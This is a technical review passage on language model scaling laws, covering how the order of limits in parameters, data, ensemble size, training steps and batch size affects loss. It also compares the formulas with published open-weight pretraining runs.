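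| Recipe | What goes to infinity | Estimated limiting loss |
|---|---|---|
| One model, tuned weight decay | N | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, settings tuned for one model | K | 3.34 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, settings tuned for a large ensemble | K | 3.27 |
| Ensemble of ever-larger models | K, then N | 3.17 |

The difference between 3.43 and 3.17 means that the last recipe gives the correct next token about a 30% higher probability, in geometric mean.

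Model size and ensemble size can't replace each other. An endless ensemble of 150-million-parameter models has a worse limit than a single ever-larger model, so members need a minimum size before averaging more of them beats enlarging one model. Vyas and colleagues found that averaging several narrow networks didn't match one wide network, but their main experiments used each example only once. With heavily repeated data, independently trained models overfit in different ways, and averaging removes some of these differences. Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li in which data contain several useful features, a single network tends to learn only one of them, and different ensemble members learn different ones.

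A small model trained with a different recipe can reach a lower loss than the limit estimated for infinite capacity. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight models to generate new text, then trained a fresh model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36, below the 3.43 estimated for an infinitely large single model. The 3.43 estimate therefore applies to one way of training on those tokens and does not measure all the information they contain.

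### When the order of N and K is irrelevant

The last row of the table is a double limit. Kim and colleagues first estimated the loss of an infinite ensemble at each of four model sizes, then extrapolated those estimates to infinite model size. They could in principle have taken the model size to infinity first.

Let f(N, K) be the lowest loss that K models with N parameters each can achieve across all training settings. If f never rises when N or K grows and the other stays fixed, the monotonicity condition applies, and taking N to infinity before K gives the same limit as taking K first. The loss also approaches this limit if a developer splits a compute budget optimally between N and K as the budget grows without bound.

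The condition depends on choosing new settings for every model size. With weight decay fixed at 0.1, a larger model can be worse, so the argument fails. Tuning weight decay once isn't enough either. When Kim and colleagues found the best value for the smallest model and reused it for the larger ones, the loss no longer fell steadily.

The limit also depends on whether the settings are tuned for one model or for the whole ensemble. Choosing the best settings for one model and then enlarging the ensemble gives a limit of 3.34. Kim and colleagues reached 3.27 by choosing the settings that gave the best limit for an infinite ensemble, which usually meant half the weight decay and twice as many passes. Each member then overfits more and is worse by itself, but the ensemble is better.

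Kim and colleagues saw no violation of the condition when they tuned regularization. They tested four model sizes and ensembles of up to five members, and calculated the limit in only one order. Even if the true limits are equal, estimates from two different sequences of fitted curves could differ. Repeating the analysis with three random seeds changed the estimate of the single-model limit by at most 0.02. The ensemble limit is probably less certain because it requires a second extrapolation.

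They also repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated the results to unlimited data. The estimated final losses were similar for all the recipes, between 1.89 and 1.96. If the extrapolation is right, the recipe affects how much a model can learn from a limited dataset, but it has little effect once the data also go to infinity.

### Formulas for repeated data

Several groups have tried to describe this behaviour with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small training runs. The usual starting point is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 for training without repetition:

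loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. In this law, a repeated token counts the same as a new one.

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with an effective amount of data. If D counts distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first,

effective data = D × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

where R* is a fitted constant. The first few repetitions are worth almost as much as new text, and later ones add less and less, so the effective data can't exceed D × (1 + R*). A similar formula limits the value of having too many parameters. Under this law the loss never rises with N or R, so the order in which they grow can't matter.

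Real models can get worse, however. According to Kim and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this and left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a cost for overfitting instead. The simplest version of their law is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(D(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/D

where P measures how strongly the training recipe overfits. Repeated tokens still help through the third term, but they also add to the fourth. The penalty contains the same ratio N/D as the regression example, and the order of limits has similar effects. For a fixed number of repetitions R:

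- If D goes to infinity first and N follows, the loss tends to E.
- If N goes to infinity first, the loss goes to infinity.
- If both grow with N = cD, the loss tends to E + PRc.

The formula's prediction of infinite loss is an extrapolation from models with at most a billion parameters. The formula also has no second descent, so it would be wrong for any model whose loss falls again at larger sizes.

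In the range that matters in practice, the penalty leads to better compute allocations. Lovelace and colleagues used three scaling laws to allocate a fixed compute budget for training on 500 million distinct tokens, then trained the resulting models. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeated tokens as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
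| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

This test used a more flexible version of the law, in which the damage grows faster than linearly with both the number of repetitions and the model size. Under this law, larger models and fewer passes are better beyond a certain budget. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the fitted overfitting coefficient, P, by about 70%. That only postpones the problem, because the penalty still diverges as the model size, N, grows if P is fixed at any positive value. To avoid this, P has to shrink as the model grows, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that larger models need more weight decay.

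### What remains after tuning every model

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) modelled the best loss after tuning. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four datasets of 100 to 400 million tokens, and searched for the best settings for each of the 20 combinations.

The Chinchilla law predicts that moving from 100 to 400 million tokens should reduce the loss by the same amount for every model, because its terms for N and D are separate. In the experiments, the reduction was greater for larger models. This makes sense, since a small model lacks the capacity to use much of the additional text. Xu and colleagues combined the two terms in a law called SoftQ:

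loss = E + (A/N^ρ + B/D^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how sharply the bottleneck shifts from capacity to data. When fitted to the three smaller datasets, the law predicted the results on the largest with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. It also fitted Kim and colleagues' results better.

In SoftQ, sending data D to infinity at fixed capacity N leaves an error proportional to N^(−α), and sending N to infinity at fixed D leaves one proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)). Both errors vanish when the other quantity also goes to infinity, so the limits commute. The limits don't commute under Lovelace and colleagues' law with fixed settings. Whether the order of the capacity and data limits matters for a language model's loss can therefore depend on whether the developer retunes the training recipe as the model grows.

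The value of the common limit is much less certain. With D in billions of tokens, Xu and colleagues' fit for infinitely large models is

loss = 0.306 + 2.249 / D^0.125

so the loss would eventually fall to about 0.31, whereas Kim and colleagues' estimates were about 1.9. Both groups used text from the same web collection, but their setups differed, and at 200 million tokens their single-model limits are already about 3.06 and 3.43. The gap in the final limit is still far larger. Small datasets evidently don't determine what happens with unlimited data, even when the formula predicts nearby results accurately.

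Xu and colleagues also improved on the results from weight decay by training models to predict the next token both from the original text and from a copy with randomly hidden tokens. This lowered the loss by 0.006 for the smallest model and by about 0.03 for the two largest. They estimate that, in the limit of infinite model size, the method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text.

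### Predicting the settings instead of searching for them

Searching for the best settings at every size takes too much compute for large training runs. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (October 2026), Baron, Berman and colleagues tried to predict them from smaller runs. By their formula, doubling the model size raises the best weight decay by about 32%, doubling the number of passes raises it by about 58%, and doubling the dataset lowers it by about 45%.

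Under this formula, the best weight decay falls by 28% when the model and dataset both double in size. But Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay stayed near 0.8 when N/D was constant. The two groups used different optimizers, so a rule for scaling the model and data together may not carry over to another training recipe.

Baron and colleagues tested their method on 100 million tokens. With fixed settings and one model, the lowest loss was 3.35, at about 10^19 arithmetic operations, and using more compute raised it. Predicting the settings lowered the loss, but it still began to rise at higher compute. When they also used ensembles, the loss kept falling, to 3.27 at 10^19 operations and below 3.20 at 10^20.

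The rise for single models seems to conflict with the steady improvement Kim and colleagues found. Baron and colleagues suggest that their formulas had to extrapolate to much larger models or many more passes than those used to fit them. If so, the predicted settings may have been poor, and a full search might still have found a better large model. But their scaling law also includes an overfitting penalty that grows with N after tuning, so it doesn't support the assumption that a larger single model is always at least as good.

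An ensemble largely avoids this disagreement because its members don't need to keep growing. In Baron and colleagues' recommendations for a fixed dataset, model size and the number of passes rise quickly at first and then level off, and most of the additional compute goes into more members. For 100 million tokens, a second member becomes worthwhile at about 2 × 10^19 operations. Under their law, an ensemble of K models with N parameters each is not equivalent to one model with KN parameters, because enlarging a model speeds up overfitting while adding a member usually reduces it. The result of sending capacity to infinity before data therefore also depends on whether the additional parameters enlarge a model or add members.

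## What happens when parameters, data and steps grow together?

Developers usually increase parameters, data and training steps together, because a larger compute budget allows more of all three. Under the standard formula for language model loss, the loss approaches the same value whichever quantity goes to infinity first, but how quickly it does so depends on how the developer splits the budget. The formula describes only the loss, so it doesn't determine whether different orders produce the same network.

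### Splitting a compute budget

Training processes each token in two passes. In the forward pass, which computes the network's prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, costs about twice as much. The compute needed to train on D tokens, measured in arithmetic operations, is therefore about

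C = 6ND

At a fixed C, doubling the size of a model means halving its data.

To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final losses to the formula that became the Chinchilla law:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the entropy of text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The capacity term, A/N^α, is the approximation error of a model with N parameters. The data term, B/D^β, combines estimation error with optimization error, because each run made at most one pass over its data and stopped before converging. The number of steps has no term of its own. Hoffmann and colleagues chose batch sizes by rules of thumb and didn't study their effect on the loss.

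To see where the loss is lowest at fixed compute, suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and its dataset 1% smaller. The capacity term falls by about α% of its value, and the data term rises by about β% of its value. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as √C, and the best ratio D/N is (B/A)^(1/α) at every budget. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the fitted exponents are close enough for the best ratio to stay nearly constant. With both exponents at 0.35, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter requires B to be about 2.85 times A.

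### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their predictions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With their published coefficients, the formula gives

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

If only N goes to infinity, the capacity term disappears and the loss falls to about 1.85. If only D does, the loss falls to about 1.77.

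These coefficients were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and refitted the same formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding the exponents in the published text had made the predictions worse. The table compares the two fits for Chinchilla.

| | Original coefficients | Re-fitted coefficients |
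|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| α and β | 0.34 and 0.28 | 0.35 and 0.37 |
| Capacity term | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss if only N goes to infinity | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Loss if only D goes to infinity | 1.77 | 1.90 |

Under the original coefficients, Chinchilla would have gained about twice as much from unlimited data as from unlimited parameters. Under the new ones, the gains are nearly equal, as expected when compute is split almost optimally between parameters and data. For Chinchilla's budget of about 6 × 10^23 operations, the re-fitted formula gives an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what Hoffmann and colleagues used. Their own fitted formula gave about 40 billion parameters for a similar budget, but another of their methods gave 67 billion.

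The re-fit also changes how the best D/N behaves in the limit. The ratio rises by about 25% for each tenfold increase in compute with the original exponents, but falls by about 6% with the new ones. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the best N grows as C^0.51, with a standard error of 0.02 in the exponent, so the data can't show whether the ratio stays constant, slowly rises or slowly falls. A very slow drift makes little difference to real budgets, but it eventually takes the ratio to zero or infinity.

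### The path sets the speed

The limits of N and D commute in this formula. Taking D to infinity removes the data term and taking N to infinity removes the capacity term, so the loss approaches E in either order. The loss never rises when N or D increases, so the monotonicity condition applies and the loss also approaches E along every joint path on which both grow without bound.

The paths differ in speed. Suppose N grows as C^a and D as C^(1−a). The part of the loss above E eventually shrinks as C^(−p), where p is the smaller of αa and β(1−a), because the slower term dominates. With the re-fitted exponents:

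| Path | N grows as | D grows as | p | Extra compute needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | C | Fixed | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 0.10 | About 1,100 times |
| Equal growth | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 0.17 | About 54 times |
| Best split | C^0.51 | C^0.49 | 0.18 | About 49 times |
| Data only | Fixed | C | 0 | No amount is enough |

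The second row shows the allocation that Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020, which many developers followed. For a tenfold increase in compute, they advised making the model about 5.5 times as large and the dataset 1.8 times as large. Over a millionfold increase, D/N would fall by a factor of almost 600. This path resembles the parameters-first limit, although the data still grow without bound.

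Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate schedule. Developers normally lower the learning rate during training, and a model does best if the decrease finishes when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been if the run had been planned to end there. They therefore underestimated how well short runs could do and how much a small model could achieve with the compute it was given. Most of their models were also much smaller than those in the later study.

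Two direct comparisons support the later allocation. At 10^21 operations, Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model at about the size given by each rule. The later rule's model, with 2.8 billion parameters, reached a lower loss than the earlier rule's, with 4.7 billion. Chinchilla also beat Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same compute. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

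### Equal losses and different functions

The same loss can come from very different combinations of N and D. By the re-fitted formula, these three models all have a loss of 1.97:

- A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.
- A model with 11 billion parameters, trained on unlimited data.
- An infinitely large model, trained on 190 billion tokens.

The small model might fail on predictions that require a complicated calculation, while the infinitely large one might fail on predictions that require a fact missing from its training text.

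If E is the entropy of text, the gap of 0.16 between the loss and E measures the average distance between a model's probabilities and the true ones. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that a model gives to any set of next tokens can be wrong by up to 0.28 on average. Two models with this loss could therefore differ by up to 0.56 on average.

This bound goes to zero as the loss approaches E, so in the limit both orders would produce the same probabilities on typical training text. But the argument doesn't guarantee this for text extremely rare or absent in the training data, because such text contributes almost nothing to the loss. The argument also requires E to be the true entropy, but E is only a fitted constant. The two estimates of E above differ by 0.12, nearly as much as the gap that remains for Chinchilla.

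### Why the formula can't describe overfitting

In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a larger N always lowers the predicted loss, so the formula can't describe double descent or the overfitting that Kim and colleagues found with ordinary weight decay. The formula's success on runs that repeat little or no data is not evidence that the limits commute when data are scarce.

Even without repetition, the formula can fail if the model is large compared with its data. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of these models had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute, and the team couldn't explain why. These runs were the closest to the parameters-first limit, where the order of limits would matter most, so the formula is least reliable there.

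Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula with an explicit overfitting term. In its simplest form, it adds a falling power law to a rising one:

loss = b × x^(−c) + g × x^h

Here x is a quantity such as model size, and the other letters are positive constants. The loss falls while the first term dominates and rises once the second does. The full formula covers several quantities at once and can cap the overfitting term, so the loss can stay finite when capacity outgrows data. In Lovelace and colleagues' law, the loss goes to infinity in that case. Caballero and colleagues report much more accurate extrapolations than with earlier formulas, but their formula has many more constants to fit. Whether its limits commute depends on the values of those constants.

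### Which quantity is the bottleneck?

A power law in one quantity can arise in two ways, which Bahri and colleagues distinguished in 2021:

- **Resolution-limited.** One quantity is scarce and the others are effectively unlimited. The loss falls as a power of the scarce quantity, and the exponent depends on the data and the task.
- **Variance-limited.** The growing quantity is already plentiful, and a different one sets a floor. The loss approaches that floor as 1/D or 1/n, where n is the width, whatever the task.

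If a developer keeps widening a network while the dataset size D stays fixed, the loss that remains at infinite width is resolution-limited by the data. The difference between a finite network's loss and that infinite-width loss is variance-limited, like the 1/n gap that Atanasov and colleagues measured.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula doesn't include this distinction. At fixed depth, 1/n is proportional to N^(−0.5), but the formula's gap to the fixed-data floor shrinks more slowly, as about N^(−0.35). The SoftQ law of Xu and colleagues is more flexible because its gap can shrink at a different rate from the one set by the capacity exponent.

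Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, offer a simple explanation of where the resolution-limited exponents come from. They treat learning as working through a list of patterns, from common to rare, in which the k-th pattern has a frequency proportional to k^(−z), with z greater than 1. If a model has learned the first K patterns, its excess loss is the total frequency of the others, which is proportional to K^(−(z−1)). Each resource limits K differently:

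- With N parameters, a model can store at most about N patterns, so the loss falls as N^(−(z−1)).
- In D examples, the k-th pattern appears about D × k^(−z) times. The dataset therefore covers only about the first D^(1/z) patterns, and the loss falls as D^(−(z−1)/z).

With z = 1.5, these are N^(−0.5) and D^(−0.33). Limited training time adds a third error, because gradient descent takes longer to learn rare patterns. The excess loss is roughly the largest of the three errors, so it goes to zero whatever order the resources grow in, as long as all of them eventually grow.

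Zou and colleagues argue that the Kaplan and Hoffmann rules solve the same problem under different bottlenecks. This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation, since a badly matched learning rate schedule can make optimization the bottleneck. But that doesn't mean the two rules are equally good for a developer who can adjust the schedule.

The theory assumes that models learn common patterns before rare ones, whether parameters, data or training steps limit them. If this were exactly true, two models with the same loss would have learned the same patterns, and the loss would determine much more of the learned function than it otherwise does. The fitted loss curves can't test this assumption because they don't show which patterns a model has learned.

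### When feature learning improves the exponent

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan published a dynamical model of scaling in 2024 that covered only the kernel regime. Their 2025 paper, *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, extends the model by letting the features change.

Both versions start from the NTK of an infinitely wide network and split the target into patterns, ordered from fastest to slowest to learn with this kernel. The learning speed of the k-th pattern falls as k^(−c), with c greater than 1. The part of the target beyond the first k patterns shrinks as k^(−cs), so a larger s means an easier task. A network with N parameters has access to only N random combinations of the patterns and trains on fresh examples for T steps.

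In the kernel regime, if s is below 2 and we ignore constant factors, the excess loss is approximately the sum of four terms:

| Term | Source of the error |
|---|---|
| T^(−s) | Too few steps, even with unlimited parameters |
| N^(−cs) | Too few parameters, even with unlimited steps |
| T^(−(1−1/c)) / N | Temporary effects of the network's finite size |
| T^(−(2−1/c)) × learning rate / batch size | Noise from using a small batch at each step |

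T^(−s) and N^(−cs) are resolution-limited terms. All four terms vanish when N and T both go to infinity, so the order of the limits doesn't affect the final loss.

Feature learning leaves N^(−cs) unchanged. On tasks with s below 1, which Bordelon and colleagues call hard, it changes T^(−s) to T^(−2s/(1+s)). On easier tasks it can reduce the loss by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent.

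| s | Exponent in the kernel regime | Exponent with feature learning | Steps to halve the error, kernel regime | Steps to halve the error, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1,024 times as many | 45 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 4 times as many | 2.8 times as many |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.8 times as many | 1.8 times as many |

The difference arises because the initial kernel can represent a hard target only with infinitely large weights. The weights therefore keep growing during training, and the kernel grows with them, which speeds up the learning of later patterns. On an easy task the required weights are finite, so this acceleration eventually stops.

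The order of limits affects the exponent here, but not the final loss. Let g be the speed at which the features change. If g goes to zero before training gets long, the network keeps the kernel exponent forever. At any fixed g above zero, it switches to the better exponent after roughly g^(−(1+s)/(1−s)) steps. For s = 0.5 and g = 0.1, that is about 1,000 steps.

Feature learning also changes the best way to spend compute. On a hard task, the best split balances the loss term for too few steps against the term for too few parameters. With c = 1.5 and s = 0.5, the best parameter count N grows with compute C as C^0.40 in the kernel regime and as C^0.47 with feature learning. Feature learning speeds up training, so fewer steps are needed and more of the budget should go into parameters.

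Bordelon and colleagues tested the predicted exponents on nonlinear networks. The predictions matched well for four-layer networks learning functions of adjustable difficulty on a circle, and for image networks learning from a million generated digits. On five million generated colour images, the loss followed the prediction at first but later fell faster, possibly because the theory only allows features that are linear combinations of the initial ones. The theory also assumes squared loss and plain gradient descent, which language-model developers rarely use. Still, Bordelon and colleagues point out that real datasets usually fall in the hard category. This may help explain why Vyas and colleagues found better exponents in trained networks than in their kernels.

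### Loss curves that collapse onto one another

A scaling law for the final loss says little about how training gets there. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, compared whole loss curves. They trained transformers with 10 to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves or images converted into tokens, and increased the data with model size in the compute-optimal proportion. For each run, they calculated

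normalized loss = (loss after a fraction x of training − E) / (final loss − E)

Qiu and colleagues divided the loss in each run by that run's final loss, and the resulting curves for different model sizes were almost identical. When the learning rate fell to zero, these normalized curves differed less between sizes than the original loss curves differed between repeated runs of one model. They call this supercollapse. It occurs because dividing by the final loss cancels much of the random variation within a run. Lowering the learning rate helps because little new noise accumulates near the end of training.

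For a constant learning rate, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula explains the collapse. After a fraction x of training, a model has seen xD tokens, so its data term is x^(−β) times its final value. At the best split, the final data term is α/β times the capacity term. Writing r for α/β, the normalized loss is therefore

(r × x^(−β) + 1) / (r + 1)

N has cancelled out, so with the re-fitted exponents, a model of any size is 64% above its final excess loss after a tenth of training and 14% above it halfway through. If the data grow too fast or too slowly, the ratio of the two terms changes with model size and the curves separate. In the chess experiment, Qiu and colleagues let the data grow as N^1.2 instead of the estimated best N^1.02. The final losses were only slightly worse, but the curves visibly no longer collapsed onto one another.

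In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the normalized curves stay together until the end of training because training length grows with model size. This is evidence for a joint limit in model size and training time. Limits taken at a fixed number of steps don't establish a joint limit, and Vyas and colleagues found that networks of different widths became less alike during long runs.

Language models with billions of parameters behave similarly under the right conditions. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, trained a family called Celerity with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves collapsed when three things matched across sizes: the ratio D/N, the shape of the learning rate schedule, and the quantity

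τ = batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × D)

τ is the length of AdamW's memory as a fraction of the training run. It matters because a short memory lets the loss fall quickly at first but leaves more noise at the end. Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size separately in a model with 610 million parameters, and settings with the same τ gave curves of almost the same shape.

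The ratio D/N doesn't have to be compute-optimal. Bergsma and colleagues trained Celerity models at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. The curves dropped earlier and then flattened for longer at higher ratios. This suggests a different joint limit for each combination of D/N, τ and schedule.

Collapse can also help detect training problems early. In a Celerity run with 1.8 billion parameters, a numerical fault made the run depart from the shared curve well before the loss began to rise.

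However, the theory doesn't yet match all the evidence. The derivation gives an exact collapse only if E is subtracted from the loss, and this worked best in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, but Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment without subtracting anything. A whole curve also contains more information than a final loss. In one of Qiu and colleagues' experiments, small networks trained with and without μP reached nearly identical final losses, but their normalized curves showed different training dynamics. Even a whole curve, though, doesn't determine the learned function.

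### Separating steps from batch size

D is the product of the batch size and the number of steps, so "unlimited data" can mean an unlimited number of steps, an unlimited batch size, or both. A law from July 2026 gives each its own term. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, models the loss as

loss = E + A/N^α + F/(batch size)^u + H/T^v

where F, H, u and v are fitted constants. If the number of steps T goes to infinity at a fixed batch size, the term with F remains. If the batch size goes to infinity at a fixed T, the term with H remains. D is infinite in both cases, but the loss reaches the value set by model size only if both quantities grow. The limits still commute, since the loss ends at E in any order once N, T and the batch size have all gone to infinity.

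For a given D, the formula has a best batch size, measured in tokens. On a public collection of training runs, Schaipp estimated it as

best batch size = 0.67 × D^0.566

For 10 billion training tokens, this gives batches of about 300,000 tokens and 33,000 steps. For 100 billion, it gives batches of about 1.1 million tokens and 89,000 steps. At the best batch size, the two terms combine into a single power of D, so the law takes the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. That formula therefore assumes a particular path on which steps and batch size grow together.

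Schaipp's law is better supported as a rule for choosing batch sizes than as a description of the limits. Its estimate of the best batch size is close to an earlier estimate from the same runs, and barely changes when Schaipp fits the law to only 28% of them. But the fit gives E ≈ 0, which is impossible if E is the entropy of text, and its predicted losses are inaccurate for the smallest and largest datasets. Schaipp warns that the law isn't reliable for dividing compute between N and D.

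The floor at a fixed batch size is particularly uncertain. In Bordelon and colleagues' model, the noise from small batches fades as T grows, even at a fixed batch size. Their targets contain no randomness, so the noise disappears along with the error, whereas the next word in a text is never fully predictable. Schaipp's runs used AdamW on real text, which is closer to practice, but finite runs can't show whether the loss would level off or just fall more slowly.

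The batch size can also change during a run. In *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, Li, Bu and Xu (2026) derived the best batch size schedule for a given learning rate schedule, and it doesn't depend on the model's size. A constant batch size is best if the learning rate falls linearly to zero, but the batch size should change if the learning rate follows a cosine-shaped decrease. Their schedules improved compute efficiency by 6% to 15% and preserved the collapse of the loss curves. They also compared runs that had the same number of tokens and the same ratio of learning rate to batch size at every point. The loss was 0.02 to 0.74 lower when they lowered the learning rate than when they raised the batch size, so the final model depends on how the learning rate and batch size change during training as well as on the totals of parameters, data and steps.

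## Which ordering does frontier pretraining resemble?

During pretraining, the longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers have published enough about some recent runs to compare them with the theoretical limits. In these runs, the amount of data and the number of training steps are both large compared with the network's width, so the width-first limit describes them poorly. The closest match is a joint limit in which capacity, data and training steps all grow, with many tokens per parameter.

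### Documented training runs

The table below lists open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router in each layer picks a few of many small blocks of neurons, called experts, to process each token. The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters that process a given token.

The figures come from *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and from DeepSeek's reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Parameters are in billions, tokens in trillions and batch sizes in millions of tokens.

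| Model | Width | Layers | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 1,536 | 28 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 5.0 | 5,700 | 5,700 | 8.4 | 600,000 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 5,120 | 64 | 32 | 32 | 21.9 | 680 | 680 | 19.9 | 1,100,000 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 2,560 | 48 | 36 | 4.7 | 21.9 | 610 | 4,700 | 19.9 | 1,100,000 |
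| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 6,144 | 61 | 376 | 24 | 15.1 | 40 | 640 | 33.6 | 450,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 43 | 284 | 13 | 32 | 110 | 2,500 | up to 75.5 | at least 424,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 61 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 21 | 670 | up to 94.4 | at least 350,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5,120 | 40 | 552 | 16 | 45 | 82 | 2,800 | 100.6 | 447,000 |

The DeepSeek-V4 runs started with smaller batches, so dividing their tokens by the largest batch size gives a lower bound on the number of steps. The parameter count for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash excludes 196 billion parameters in lookup tables.

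Total parameters in this table vary by a factor of about 1,800, but width varies by a factor of less than five. Developers now add capacity mainly by adding experts. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts per layer, but its width is 7,168, the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. A theory in which width goes to infinity therefore no longer describes the main way models grow.

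Many developers publish much less. Mistral (2025) reports that its Large 3 model has 675 billion total parameters and 41 billion active ones, but the European Open Source AI Index lists no information about its pretraining data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon says its Nova models learn from licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available data, but the number of layers, the width and the parameter count were still not public in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these figures for their leading models either. Outsiders can't calculate the ratios for those models, which may lie on a different path.

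### One run worked through

K2-Horizon 32B is the simplest case because it is dense, meaning that every parameter processes every token. Its ratios are:

| Ratio | Value | Regime it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| T/n (steps to width) | 1,100,000 / 5,120 ≈ 215 | Long training, where finite-width effects have time to build up |
| D/n (tokens to width) | 21.9 trillion / 5,120 ≈ 4.3 billion | Far from the kernel regime |
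| D/N (tokens to parameters) | 21.9 trillion / 32.2 billion ≈ 680 | Plentiful data, far from interpolation |

**T/n** is the hardest ratio to interpret. In Montanari and Urbani's two-layer network, overfitting starts when the training time t reaches about n. Their t measures how far the weights have had time to move, not the number of steps, so we can't conclude from a ratio of 215 that this run is far past that point.

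Training time can also be measured in units of AdamW's weight-decay timescale, which is 1/(learning rate × weight decay). With the run's learning rate of 0.00015 and weight decay of 0.06, this is about 111,000 steps, and the run lasts about ten such periods. If one period counts as t = 1, then t/n is about 0.002, well before the threshold. The two measures differ by a factor of about 100,000, so we can't tell from T/n alone which phase of training the model is in. The theory's late phase also requires a network to fit the noise in examples it sees repeatedly, and 32 billion parameters are far too few to do that for 22 trillion tokens.

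The ratio of training tokens to width, **D/n**, gives a clearer answer. Vyas and colleagues note that a network matches its NTK when its width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in frontier pretraining the number of tokens exceeds the width by a factor of billions. Tokens are not independent examples, since neighbouring words depend on each other and web pages contain duplicated text. But even if only one token in a thousand counted as an independent example, the ratio would still be about four million.

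The run's D/N is also far from the double descent peak, which lies near one example per parameter in linear regression. For this run, the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted predicts a capacity term of about 0.108 and a data term of about 0.027, so most of the reducible loss comes from limited capacity. This resembles the data-first limit, where limited capacity is the only source of error left.

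None of the thresholds carries over exactly. A two-layer theory has one width, while this transformer has at least three: 5,120 for the running signal, 26,624 inside each feed-forward block and 128 for each attention head. T/n ranges from 41 to 8,600 depending on which width is used as n. The constants in these theories also depend on the optimizer, the activation function and the structure of the data. A ratio is therefore informative only if it is extreme under every reasonable definition, as D/n is.

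The depth-to-width ratio is 64/5,120, or 0.0125. In the untrained linear networks that Li studied, this ratio changes the average squared signal energy by only about 2.5%, so the order of the depth and width limits probably matters little at initialization.

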